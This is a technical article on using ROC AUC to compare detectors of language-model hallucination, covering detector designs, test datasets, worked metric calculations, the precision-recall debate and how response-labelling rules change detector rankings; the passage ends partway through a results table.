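# ROC AUC for comparing hallucination detectors: dataset choice, run-to-run variation and claims of superiority

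## Hallucination detectors, their test datasets and how a comparison is run

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. This procedure does not check the text against facts or a source document, and models regularly produce fluent statements that are false or have no basis in the text the user supplied. Researchers call such output hallucination. A hallucination detector scores each response, with a higher score meaning the response is more likely hallucinated, so that a person or program can hold back or double-check the highest-scoring responses.

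Papers that propose a new detector usually compare it with older ones by ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated response scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. The language model, the dataset, the rule for labelling responses and the random split of the data can each change which detector scores highest.

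### Two senses of hallucination

"Hallucination" can mean that a response is false about the world, whatever text the model was given, or that the supplied text doesn't support the response, even if it is true. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) calls the first "factuality hallucination" and the second "faithfulness hallucination".

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives examples of two kinds of hallucination. A model that reports the extinction of the "Parisian Tiger" in 1885 has invented an animal. A model that summarises an article about the approval of the first Ebola vaccine, and says that China has started testing a COVID-19 vaccine, has added a claim that is not in the article, although the claim could well be true.

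A claim in a news summary can be true even if the article doesn't support it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an article on Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One model's summary dated the election to 2016, which is correct but never stated in the article. However, when annotators checked summaries of 500 articles, they found that over 90% of the information that models had added from outside the article was wrong.

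*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input, so a false answer is not necessarily a hallucination. Suppose a model whose training data stop in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, and it answers Tokyo. The answer is false, since Paris had hosted the Games by then, but it is not a hallucination under this definition because it agrees with the training data. The distinction is sensible for model builders because the two kinds of error need different remedies (teaching the model to decline does nothing for outdated knowledge). But it is hard to apply when testing detectors, because testers can rarely search the training data. *HalluLens* uses Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models trained on it.

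Most detector studies define hallucination broadly, counting a response as hallucinated if it is false or unsupported, and each study sets its own rule for deciding which responses qualify. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the definition directly shapes what a benchmark measures.

### What the detectors compute

The cheapest detectors reuse the probabilities that the model computed while writing. Perplexity measures how improbable the response was, per token, by the model's own reckoning. For a prompt x and a response of T tokens y₁ … y_T, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, define it as

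−(1/T) Σ log p(y_t | y₁ … y_{t−1}, x).

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors, takes the exponential of the same quantity. This changes the scores but not their order, and ROC AUC depends only on order. Maximum entropy usually measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the candidate next tokens at each position, and takes the largest value in the response. It can therefore flag a response because of a single very uncertain token, which perplexity would miss because it is an average.

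Another family of detectors samples several answers to the same question, on the assumption that well-founded answers tend to stay the same while invented details vary. SelfCheckGPT compares each sentence of the main response with the extra samples and gives a high score where they contradict it. Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning and computes −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share. If three of five equally weighted answers name one person and two name another, the result is about 0.67; if all five agree, it is 0. EigenScore measures how widely the model's internal vectors scatter, using one vector per answer, rather than comparing texts. Its score is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues of the vectors' covariance matrix. All three methods miss errors that the model repeats in every sample.

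SAPLMA, MIND and PRISM are classifiers that take as input the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes at each layer when predicting the next token. SAPLMA is a small neural network trained on labelled responses. PRISM works the same way, but first adds a prompt meant to make the difference between true and false easier to find in the hidden states. MIND's designers avoided hand labelling by constructing training labels automatically. Li and colleagues found this method too closely tied to its original setting and trained MIND on their benchmark's own labels instead, so results for "MIND" in two papers can come from quite different training.

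HaloScope starts from unlabelled responses. It looks for a subspace of the hidden states in which some responses differ from the rest, uses this to estimate which ones are hallucinated, and trains a classifier on those estimates. But Li and colleagues' implementation uses the true training labels to choose the number of dimensions, the direction of the score and the cut-off for the estimates, which removes much of the benefit of working from unlabelled responses.

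*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) presents TOHA, which uses attention weights. These weights record how strongly each token draws on each earlier one, and a model computes many sets of them in parallel, one per attention head. For one head, TOHA treats 1 minus the attention weight as the distance between two tokens, finds the shortest set of links that connects every response token to the prompt, and divides its total length by the number of response tokens. A large value means that the response is only weakly connected to the prompt. The final score is the average over at most ten heads.

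Bazarova and colleagues call TOHA training-free. It fits no weights, but it needs a small labelled "probe set" to choose which attention heads to use and how many. Their experiments used 100 responses, and 50 worked nearly as well. They also tried a variant that needs no labels and averages four heads known for copying text from the prompt. On CoQA, this variant scored 0.89 for LLaMA-2-7B, against 0.90 for the full method, but 0.77 for Mistral-7B, against 0.89, so the labels improve detection for at least some models.

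Detectors thus differ in what they consume besides the response itself, and this determines what can change when somebody repeats the evaluation.

| Detector | Labelled responses needed | Extra generations per prompt | What a repetition can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, maximum entropy | None | None | Test responses |
| SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy, EigenScore | None | 1 to 20 in published comparisons | Test responses, extra samples |
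| SAPLMA, PRISM | A training set | None | Test responses, training set, the classifier's random starting point |
| MIND | None in the original design; a training set in OpenHalDet | None | As for SAPLMA |
| HaloScope | A small set for tuning; more in OpenHalDet | None | Test responses, unlabelled pool, tuning set |
| TOHA | A probe set of 50 to 100 | None | Test responses, probe set and so the choice of heads |

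Generating extra responses also takes the most computing time. Li and colleagues timed the detectors on up to 100 examples with a small Llama model. Perplexity took 4.5 seconds, while semantic entropy, with five extra responses per prompt, took 444 seconds.

### CoQA, SQuAD and XSum

These three datasets contain texts, tasks and answers or summaries written by people. They were not built to test hallucination detectors and include no language-model responses or hallucination labels, so anyone who uses them for that purpose has to produce both.

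CoQA (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2019) consists of conversations about passages from children's stories, literature, school exams, news, Wikipedia and other sources. A question can depend on the one before it, which distinguishes CoQA from ordinary reading comprehension. Bazarova and colleagues illustrate the format with a made-up passage about Henry, a village baker known for his bread and his warm smile. The first question is what Henry was known for, and the second is "What else?", which makes no sense without the first. Chen and colleagues use CoQA's development split, which has 7,983 question-answer pairs.

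SQuAD contains self-contained questions whose answers are stretches of text in a passage. Rajpurkar and colleagues introduced it in 2016 with more than 100,000 questions, according to their paper's title. In the baker example, a SQuAD-style question would be "Who was known for baking delicious bread?", and the answer would be "Henry". Version 2, from 2018, adds questions that cannot be answered from the passage. For the same baker, one such question would be how much Henry charged for the loaf.

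Papers handle these unanswerable questions differently, so a column headed "SQuAD" can refer to any of several tests. Chen and colleagues exclude them, which leaves 5,928 pairs from the version 2 development set, while Li and colleagues use version 2 because it includes them. Bazarova and colleagues cite the 2016 original and instruct the model to decline when the passage lacks the information.

XSum is a summarisation dataset. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018, *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*) collected 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017 and split them into 204,045 for training, 11,332 for validation and 11,334 for testing. The average article has 431 words and the average summary has 23. In their sample item, the article reports that a middle-aged man and a young girl died when a small plane came down on a beach south-west of Lisbon, and the summary mentions a man and a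 child, a light aircraft and a beach in Portugal.

Each reference summary is the introductory sentence a journalist wrote for the article, which the dataset's makers then separated from the rest. Journalists put facts in the opening sentence that they do not repeat below, so the reference summaries, as Maynez and colleagues point out, often contain true information that the remaining text does not support. The journalist's summary of the Goldsmith article also contains the unsupported "2016". Under a strict reading of the second sense of hallucination, some of XSum's human-written summaries would contain hallucinations.

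### From prompt to table

The comparison that Bazarova and colleagues ran is typical enough to follow step by step.

1. They gave each language model the dataset items as prompts and collected its responses. For SQuAD and XSum the prompt had no worked examples. For CoQA the earlier questions and answers of the conversation served as examples.
2. They labelled each response as hallucinated or grounded. For the two question-answering datasets they first compared the response with the reference answer and then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, review the suspicious cases; for XSum they relied on GPT-4o alone. They also selected responses to keep the two classes roughly balanced. For Mistral-7B this left 776 hallucinated and 776 grounded responses on CoQA, 311 and 389 on SQuAD, and 301 and 448 on XSum.
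3. They ran nine detectors, which each assigned a number to every test response. The detectors that need extra samples or a probe set got them at this point.
4. They computed the ROC AUC of each detector on a test set holding 25% of the responses.
5. They repeated the evaluation five times with different splits of the data.
6. They averaged the five values, printed the spread over the runs after a plus-or-minus sign, and set the best average for each language model and dataset in bold.

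Generating and labelling responses creates a new dataset for every language model. Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-7B may summarise the same BBC articles, but they make different mistakes, so their results on "XSum" are based on different responses, with different proportions of hallucinations. A setting is one combination of language model and dataset, and a detector's ROC AUC always applies to a particular setting.

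Li and colleagues store one set of responses and five extra samples per prompt, then give the same material to every detector that can use it, which removes one source of unfairness. They drop responses in which the model declines to answer. They use a single random seed and a single split into training, validation and test sets, so their main results have no plus-or-minus figures.

### What to ask of a single cell

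For Mistral-7B on XSum, Bazarova and colleagues' results table gives TOHA 0.66 ± 0.05. Taken at face value, TOHA scores the hallucinated summary above the grounded one in about two pairs out of three. SelfCheckGPT has 0.66 ± 0.04 in the same column, and maximum entropy has 0.71 ± 0.02, in bold. Before concluding anything from these numbers, a reader has to ask:

- What counted as a hallucination, and who decided? Here GPT-4o did, from the article and the summary.
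- Which model wrote the responses? Here it was Mistral-7B. With responses from Qwen2.5-7B the order flips, and TOHA has 0.69 against 0.60 for maximum entropy.
- How many responses stand behind the number? There were 749 in all, so each test set held about 187, of which perhaps 75 were hallucinated.
- What changed between runs, and is the figure after the sign a standard deviation over runs or a standard error? In this table it is a standard deviation over five data splits.
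- What did each detector get to work with? TOHA had labelled responses and maximum entropy had none. SelfCheckGPT had one extra response per prompt; with 20 it reaches 0.71, level with maximum entropy.
- Did anybody test this particular difference, on the same responses? Bazarova and colleagues tested TOHA's lead over each baseline across all their settings together and found it significant (p ≤ 0.0016). That result concerns the overall ranking and leaves open whether the gap between 0.66 and 0.71 on XSum is real.

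## Computing ROC AUC and deciding when it is the right score

A detector ranks responses by score, and users flag those that score above a chosen threshold. ROC AUC summarises the detector's performance over all possible thresholds, so it suits comparisons made before a threshold is chosen.

### From scores to a curve

Two proportions describe a detector at a given threshold. The true positive rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of hallucinated responses that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of correct responses that it flags.

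Suppose a detector gives three hallucinated responses the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four correct responses the scores 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. With the threshold above 0.9, the detector flags nothing, so the curve starts at the bottom left corner. Lowering the threshold past 0.9 flags one of the three hallucinated responses, and the curve goes up by a third. Lowering it past 0.8 also flags one of the four correct responses, and the curve moves right by a quarter. The curve then goes up at 0.7, right at 0.5, up at 0.4, and right at 0.3 and 0.2, ending at the top right corner, where the detector flags everything.

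Each step to the right represents one of the four correct responses, so the column under it is ¼ wide. The column's height is the share of hallucinated responses that score higher than that correct response. From left to right, the heights are 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1, so the area is ¼ × (1/3 + 2/3 + 1 + 1) = 0.75.

Counting pairs gives the same number. The hallucinated response with 0.9 outscores all four correct ones, the one with 0.7 outscores three, and the one with 0.4 outscores two. That makes 9 of 12 pairs, or 0.75. The area has to equal this share because each column counts the pairs that involve one correct response. For m hallucinated responses with scores sᵢ and n correct responses with scores tⱼ,

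ROC AUC = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ [1(sᵢ > tⱼ) + ½ · 1(sᵢ = tⱼ)],

where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The double sum is the Mann-Whitney U statistic, which statisticians use to test whether values in one group tend to be larger than in another. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, gives another reading: the area is the average true positive rate when all false positive rates count equally.

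### Ties, chance and values below 0.5

A tied pair counts as half a win. If the hallucinated response with 0.7 had scored 0.8, it would tie with a correct response, and the total would be 9.5 of 12, or 0.79. Code that treated the tie as a win would report 0.83, and code that treated it as a loss would report 0.75. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, found that plotting tools normally count ties either as half a win or as a loss. The choice matters for detectors that produce few distinct scores, because many pairs will tie. For example, semantic entropy over five equally weighted answers can take only seven values, one for each possible combination of group sizes.

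A detector that gives every response the same score has an AUC of exactly 0.5, because every pair ties. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, but it can be noticeably higher or lower on a small test set.

An area below 0.5 means that hallucinated responses tend to score lower than correct ones. Reversing the sign of every score turns an area of A into 1 − A, so 0.37 becomes 0.63. This is legitimate if the researcher fixes the direction before looking at the test labels. If the researcher picks whichever direction gives the larger area, even random scores will give an area of 0.5 or above, and a table with no values below 0.5 may be a sign of this. Values below 0.5 do appear in published results, including some on SQuAD.

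### Why the field uses it

Detectors produce scores on different scales. The exponential form of perplexity has no upper limit, EigenScore can be negative, and a trained classifier usually gives a number between 0 and 1. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, chose ROC AUC for this reason. ROC AUC depends only on the order of each detector's scores, so they don't have to be converted to a common scale. It also doesn't require a threshold, and the choice of one would be hard to justify in a paper that proposes a detector for general use.

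Its expected value also does not depend on the share of hallucinated responses, as long as the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, demonstrated this with three simulated classifiers of different quality. They drew 10,000 scores at a time, with 1%, 10% or 50% of them from the positive class, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. The median ROC AUC of each classifier stayed put as the share changed. (The share does affect the standard error, since a rare class leaves fewer responses to estimate from.)

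In practice the condition often fails. Moving from CoQA to XSum changes the share of hallucinations, but it also changes the task, the length of the responses and the kinds of errors, which in turn change the score distributions. Because ROC AUC is invariant to class balance, a difference in balance cannot by itself explain a systematic difference in ROC AUC between two datasets, but one dataset can still be harder than the other.

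ROC AUC came into hallucination detection from research on uncertainty. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), who introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty*, treated the task as predicting whether to rely on an answer. They followed Filos and colleagues, who had used ROC AUC in a 2019 benchmark on diagnosing diabetic retinopathy. Kuhn and colleagues preferred it to the Brier score, the mean squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, because the Brier score would require the total probability of every possible wording of the right answer, and a language model only gives the probability of one wording at a time. They define ROC AUC as the probability that a correct answer has higher uncertainty than an incorrect one. This looks like a slip, since a perfect detector would then score 0.

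Chen and colleagues followed them in 2024 and added the Pearson correlation between a detector's score and the similarity of the response to the reference answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reported an average ROC AUC of 0.790 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of task and model, compared with 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignores meaning. ROC AUC is still the standard in 2026. Li and colleagues use it as the primary metric for all 17 of their datasets. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lawal, Oli and colleagues, 2026) also uses it as the primary metric and reports the area under the precision-recall curve alongside it.

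### What the area leaves out

ROC AUC does not measure calibration, which is whether responses with a score of 0.9 are hallucinated 90% of the time. Dividing every score in the example by 100 would leave the area at 0.75. A user who wants to show readers a probability of error needs to check calibration separately.

The area is also a poor guide to performance at any single threshold. Call the detector in the example A, and suppose that detector B ranks the same seven responses with two hallucinated ones first, then three correct, one hallucinated and one correct. B also wins 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 of 12 pairs, so both detectors have an area of 0.75. But someone with time to check only two responses would find two hallucinations with B and one with A. Someone who has to find all three would need to check six responses with B and five with A. The two ROC curves cross, with B's higher on the left and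 A's higher further right.

ROC curves are likely to cross when detectors are of similar quality, which is when people most need a metric to separate them. Hand cites a 1998 comparison of classifiers on ten datasets by Provost and colleagues, in which only one dataset had a classifier whose curve was never below the others.

### Precision depends on the share of hallucinations

A person who reviews flagged responses will want to know how many of them are really hallucinated. This proportion is called precision. It depends on the two rates and on the share π of hallucinated responses:

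precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR).

Suppose a detector flags 80% of hallucinated responses and 20% of correct ones. If 500 of 1,000 responses are hallucinated, it flags 400 of them along with 100 correct ones, so its precision is 80%. If only 50 are hallucinated, it flags 40 of them along with 190 correct ones, and its precision falls to about 17%. The ROC curve is the same in both cases, but in the second case a reviewer would find that about five out of six flagged responses are correct.

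This matters for reading published tables because researchers often balance the classes, as Bazarova and colleagues did on CoQA. The 30-billion-parameter model that Kuhn and colleagues used answered 82.3% of CoQA questions correctly, so about 18% of its answers were wrong. At that error rate, the detector above would have a precision of about 46%. So a user can't tell from a good ROC AUC on a balanced test set how many false alarms to expect, even if the score distributions stay the same.

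Farquhar and colleagues write that ROC AUC accounts for both precision and recall, which is loose. Recall is one of the curve's axes, but calculating precision also requires knowing the share of answers that are hallucinations.

### Measures for a particular use

Other measures can be more informative once the intended use is known. Detectors A and B, which have the same ROC AUC, illustrate how these measures differ.

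| Measure | Question it answers | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | How often does a hallucinated response outscore a correct one? | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Precision-recall area | How high is precision, averaged over the thresholds that catch each hallucination? | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| True positive rate at a false positive rate of 0 | How many hallucinations can the detector catch without any false alarm? | 33% | 67% |
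| Rejection accuracy, two responses withheld | How accurate are the remaining responses? | 60% | 80% |
| Area under the rejection-accuracy curve | How accurate are the remaining responses, averaged over all cut-offs? | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. Its area suits a reviewer who works down from the highest scores and wants to avoid checking correct responses, provided that the test set has the same share of hallucinations as the real workload. A random ranking gets an area of about π, the share of hallucinations in the test set, so the area is hard to interpret without knowing π. Treating correct responses as the positive class and reversing the scores leaves ROC AUC unchanged but generally changes the precision-recall area.

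The true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 1% or 5%, suits a system that must rarely interrupt its users. Richardson and colleagues recommend a related measure, the area under the ROC curve up to a false positive rate of 0.1, rescaled so that chance is still 0.5. In their simulations, it separated two classifiers that had the same full area, and it stayed constant when the class balance changed. Both measures use only a small part of the data. In Bazarova and colleagues' study, a test set for Mistral-7B on XSum has roughly 112 grounded summaries, so the five or six highest-scoring ones would determine the result at a false positive rate of 5%.

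Rejection accuracy suits a system that withholds its most doubtful answers. Farquhar and colleagues define it as the model's accuracy on the X% of questions whose answers the detector rates least likely to be wrong, and they summarise it over all X with the area under the curve, which they call AURAC. They tested this on 150 factual claims from biographies that GPT-4 had written. Until about 20% of the claims had been rejected, the remaining claims were more accurate with semantic entropy than with P(True), a method that asks the model to judge its own answer. Beyond that point, P(True) was slightly ahead.

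AURAC is more sensitive than ROC AUC to how accurate the language model is. Rejecting answers by random scores leaves accuracy unchanged on average, so a random detector's AURAC is roughly the model's accuracy. For the model in Kuhn and colleagues' study, that would be about 0.82 on CoQA and 0.51 on TriviaQA, where the model answered 50.6% of questions correctly. This sensitivity is fine for deciding what to deploy, since users care about the accuracy of the answers they receive, but it makes AURAC a poor basis for comparing a detector's results across language models.

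### Both areas in the endoscopy benchmark

Lawal and colleagues' benchmark shows how far ROC AUC and precision-recall area can diverge on real data. They tested nine detectors on the answers of five vision-language models, which take an image and a question as input. The test set has 366 images from inside the digestive tract with 12 questions each, giving 4,392 image-question pairs. A grading model called GREEN compared each answer with an expert-verified answer, and they counted any answer graded below perfect as hallucinated. This strict rule led to high hallucination rates, from 44.1% for Lingshu-32B to 76.5% for MedGemma-4B.

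RadFlag, a detector designed for medical images, scores an answer by how well it agrees with other sampled answers. On MedGemma-4B its ROC AUC is 0.37, so it ranks the hallucinated answer below the correct one in nearly two pairs out of three. Its precision-recall area is still 0.73 because 76.5% of the answers are hallucinated, but even a random ranking would have an area of about 0.765.

Comparing precision-recall areas across models is just as misleading. Semantic entropy on LLaVA-v1.6-7B and average token entropy on Lingshu-32B have almost the same precision-recall area (0.76 and 0.75), but their ROC AUCs are 0.49 and 0.75. The share of hallucinations is 74.0% for LLaVA-v1.6-7B, so semantic entropy reaches 0.76 there even though its ranking is no better than chance.

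Within a single model, however, two detectors with the same ROC AUC can have different precision-recall areas. On Lingshu-32B, average and maximum token entropy both have a ROC AUC of 0.75, but their precision-recall areas are 0.75 and 0.62. Average entropy must therefore put more hallucinations near the top of its ranking, and the two ROC curves must cross. A clinic with time to review only the highest-scoring answers should prefer average entropy.

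Lawal and colleagues also explain how detectors can do worse than chance. Lingshu-32B gives short answers, averaging about three words, and often repeats its mistakes. Shown an image of the cecum, the pouch at the start of the large intestine, it answered "Colon" in eight of ten samples. SelfCheckGPT therefore found few contradictions and gave this wrong answer a low score of 0.105. SelfCheckGPT's ROC AUC for this model was 0.43 over the whole test set.

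ReXTrust, a classifier that reads the language model's hidden states, had the highest ROC AUC for all five models, from 0.80 to 0.93, and led the runner-up by 0.095 to 0.335. Lawal and colleagues found each lead significant (p < 0.001). But they trained ReXTrust on up to 2,400 labelled answers per model from the same dataset, while the other detectors had no such training, so its lead reflects the labelled training data as well as the hidden states.

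They acknowledge that a clinic needs a fixed threshold, and suggest that ReXTrust is likely to have acceptable precision at 80% recall because its ROC AUC always exceeds 0.79. This doesn't follow. A detector could rank 79.9% of hallucinated answers above every correct answer and the remaining 20.1% below every correct answer. Its ROC AUC would be 0.799, about the same as ReXTrust's lowest result, but it would have to flag every correct answer to reach 80% recall. ReXTrust probably does much better than this, but only measuring its precision at 80% recall could show it.

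### Hand's coherence objection

Hand's main criticism of ROC AUC is about the costs of errors. Suppose that missing a hallucination costs c and a false alarm costs 1 − c. For each c, some threshold minimises a detector's total cost. The right c is rarely known in advance, so it is sensible to average this minimum cost over a range of plausible values.

Hand showed that ROC AUC is equivalent to such an average, but with weights on the values of c that depend on the detector's own score distributions. Comparing two detectors by ROC AUC can therefore amount to assuming that missed hallucinations are usually far worse than false alarms for one detector and only slightly worse for the other. This makes no sense, because the relative severity of the two errors depends on what a hospital or search company does with the responses, not on which detector it uses. Hand proposed the H measure, which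 applies the same weights to every detector, and gave examples in which it ranks classifiers differently from ROC AUC.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the problem arises only if one assumes that users always choose the best threshold. They considered a user who picks a response at random and uses its score as the threshold. If all combinations of cost and class share are equally likely, the expected loss is

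(1 − ROC AUC)/2 + 1/4,

and this formula is the same for every detector. Even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 1/4, because a randomly chosen threshold is often a bad one.

The reply shows that ROC AUC can be a coherent average of classification performance, but few careful users would set a threshold this way. More usefully here, Flach and colleagues also point out that the probability of a hallucinated response outscoring a correct one means the same thing for every detector. Hand's argument does not affect this interpretation, so ROC AUC is a sound measure of ranking. His objection applies when somebody assumes that a higher ROC AUC means lower misclassification costs in use.

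### The dispute over precision-recall area

Many researchers believe that the area under the precision-recall curve is a better score than ROC AUC when one class is rare. Richardson and colleagues trace this belief to a remark by Davis and Goadrich that ROC curves can look too optimistic when classes are very unequal. Saito and Rehmsmeier, who made the fullest case for it, give the example of a classifier that flags 60% of positives and 40% of negatives among 20 items. If ten of the items are positive, its precision is 0.6. If only five are, its precision falls to 0.33, while the true and false positive rates stay the same. They concluded that ROC plots can mislead about how reliable a classifier's positive predictions will be.

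Richardson and colleagues accept the arithmetic but disagree with the conclusion. They see the ROC curve's independence from the class share as a strength, and one can still compute precision from the curve once that share is known. The area under the precision-recall curve describes performance on one dataset with one class balance. They tried to correct this area for the class share by subtraction, division and rescaling, but none of these worked because the effect of the share depends on the classifier.

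McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, define a mistake as a positive and a negative that are next to each other in the ranking and in the wrong order. They prove that correcting any mistake raises ROC AUC by the same amount, while precision-recall area rises more if the mistake is near the top. Detector A makes two mistakes. Swapping the responses scored 0.8 and 0.7 raises its ROC AUC from 9/12 to 10/12, and so does swapping those scored 0.5 and 0.4. The first swap raises precision-recall area from 0.76 to 0.87, but the second raises it only to 0.81.

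They also proved that when two groups have very different shares of positives, and the scores in the low-share group are well calibrated, the correction that most improves precision-recall area will almost always be in the high-share group. A researcher who pools easy and hard questions in one test set and selects a detector by precision-recall area could therefore favour a detector that works well mainly on the hard questions.

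On this account, the choice between ROC AUC and precision-recall area should depend on which mistakes matter, not on class imbalance. McDermott and colleagues recommend treating all mistakes alike when comparing methods without a particular use in mind. Most detector papers make this kind of comparison, which favours ROC AUC. Precision-recall area suits cases where false alarms are especially harmful and attention goes to the highest scores. If missing a hallucination is much worse than a false alarm, as in the endoscopy clinic, mistakes at low scores matter most, but precision-recall area gives them the least weight. Such a clinic would learn more from the false positive rate at a fixed recall of, say, 95%.

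## Labelling responses as hallucinated or correct

To compute a ROC AUC, researchers have to know which responses are hallucinated. Test sets often contain thousands of responses, so most studies label them with an automatic rule. Two rules can disagree on more than a third of the responses, and a detector that ranks first under one rule can rank fourth under another.

### Four label rules

ROUGE-L compares a response with a reference answer. It finds the longest series of words that occur in both in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If this series has c words, the response n words and the reference k words, the usual score is

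F1 = 2c / (n + k).

A response counts as correct if its score reaches a cut-off. Wang and colleagues use 0.5, while *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.3.

An appendix to *The Illusion of Progress* gives examples of errors in both directions. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied that Jane Austen wrote it and that it came out in 1813. The reply has 12 words and the reference is "1813", so the score is 2/13, or 0.15, and the rule labels a correct answer as hallucinated. Asked how many episodes season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy* has, a model answered "23 episodes", but the reference is "24 episodes". One of the two words matches, so the score is 0.5, and the rule labels a wrong answer as correct at either cut-off.

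ROUGE-L depends strongly on response length. When the reference is a single word, a response of n words that contains it scores 2/(n + 1). To be labelled correct, the response can have at most five words at a cut-off of 0.3 and at most three at 0.5. The recall version of ROUGE-L, c/k, does not depend on response length, but a model can then pass by listing several answers, one of which is right. Neither version gives credit for synonyms. If a question asks what a topographic map shows and the reference is "relief", the answer "elevation" scores 0.

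Researchers mostly choose the cut-off by habit. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists the rules in recent papers: several use ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.5, others use a range from 0.1 to 1.0, and one uses sentence-embedding similarity with a cut-off of 0.9. It gives 0.5 as the cut-off in Kuhn and colleagues' 2023 paper, but Bazarova and colleagues cite the same paper for 0.3. A sounder method is to fit the cut-off to human labels. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) does this for each language model by choosing the cut-off on two thirds of the labelled responses and applying it to the remaining third, so that no response is classified with a cut-off that was fitted to it.

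Substring matching checks whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the response. It would accept the long answer about *Pride and Prejudice* and reject "23 episodes". But it would also accept the wrong answer "1815, not 1813", and it would still reject correct answers that use a synonym for the reference answer.

A judge model is a language model that reads the question, usually with a reference answer or source text, and decides whether the response is right. Janiak and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label each response "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse". They counted refusals as hallucinations, whereas Li and colleagues drop them from *OpenHalDet*. In one of Janiak and colleagues' settings, the answering model refused 924 of 4,150 questions, so a detector could do well partly by recognising refusals.

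Researchers check the other labelling rules against human annotation, but annotators make mistakes too. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained 18 annotators to check answers against source texts, some of which were tens of thousands of characters long. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. The researchers therefore collected up to six votes per sentence. They labelled a response as hallucinated if any sentence in it contradicted the source or added something the source didn't mention.

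### Replacing ROUGE-L with a judge

Janiak and colleagues measured how much the labelling rule matters by scoring the same detectors against labels from ROUGE-L and from the judge. They used 3,610 real Google queries from NQ-Open, 3,842 trivia questions from TriviaQA, and 4,150 questions from SQuAD, given without their passages so that the models had to answer from memory. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B wrote the answers, once with no worked examples in the prompt and once with five.

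Janiak and colleagues tested six detectors. Four were perplexity, semantic entropy, EigenScore and length-normalised entropy, which averages the per-token improbability of several sampled answers. The other two, LogDet and eRank, measure how widely the hidden states of a single response spread out. eRank, which Janiak and colleagues adapted for hallucination detection, is exp(−Σ p log p), where each p is one eigenvalue of the hidden states' covariance matrix divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. It can be read as the effective number of dimensions that the hidden states fill.

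To check the two label rules, three annotators labelled 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. ROUGE-L and the judge both had a recall of 0.957, but ROUGE-L's precision was 0.401 and the judge's was 0.736. Their agreement with the annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.142 and 0.723. All these figures fit the following counts: the annotators found 70 hallucinations, and each rule caught 67 of them. ROUGE-L also flagged 100 correct answers, and the judge flagged 24. (The paper's text says in places that ROUGE has high precision and misses many errors, which is the opposite of what its table shows.)

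Janiak and colleagues deliberately included many answers on which the two rules disagreed. One rule must be wrong in each such case, so both probably look worse than they would on a random sample. The study is good evidence that the judge is usually right when the two disagree, but it does not give ROUGE-L's precision on ordinary data. Measured against the judge's labels, ROUGE-L's precision across all three datasets averaged 0.63 for Mistral and 0.73 for Llama.

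Changing the rule changed the best detector in five of the six settings without worked examples.

| Model and dataset | Best under ROUGE-L | Same detector under the judge | Best under the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NQ-Open | eRank, 0.825 | 0.632 | Semantic entropy, 0.742 |
| Llama, SQuAD | eRank, 0.754 | 0.621 | Semantic entropy, 0.705 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | Semantic entropy, 0.769 | 0.832 | Semantic entropy, 0.832 |
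| Mistral, NQ-Open | eRank, 0.925 | 0.678 | Semantic entropy, 0.729 |
| Mistral, SQuAD | EigenScore, 0.803 | 0.648 | Semantic entropy, 0.701 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | eRank, 0.851 | 0.645 | Semantic entropy, 0.707 |

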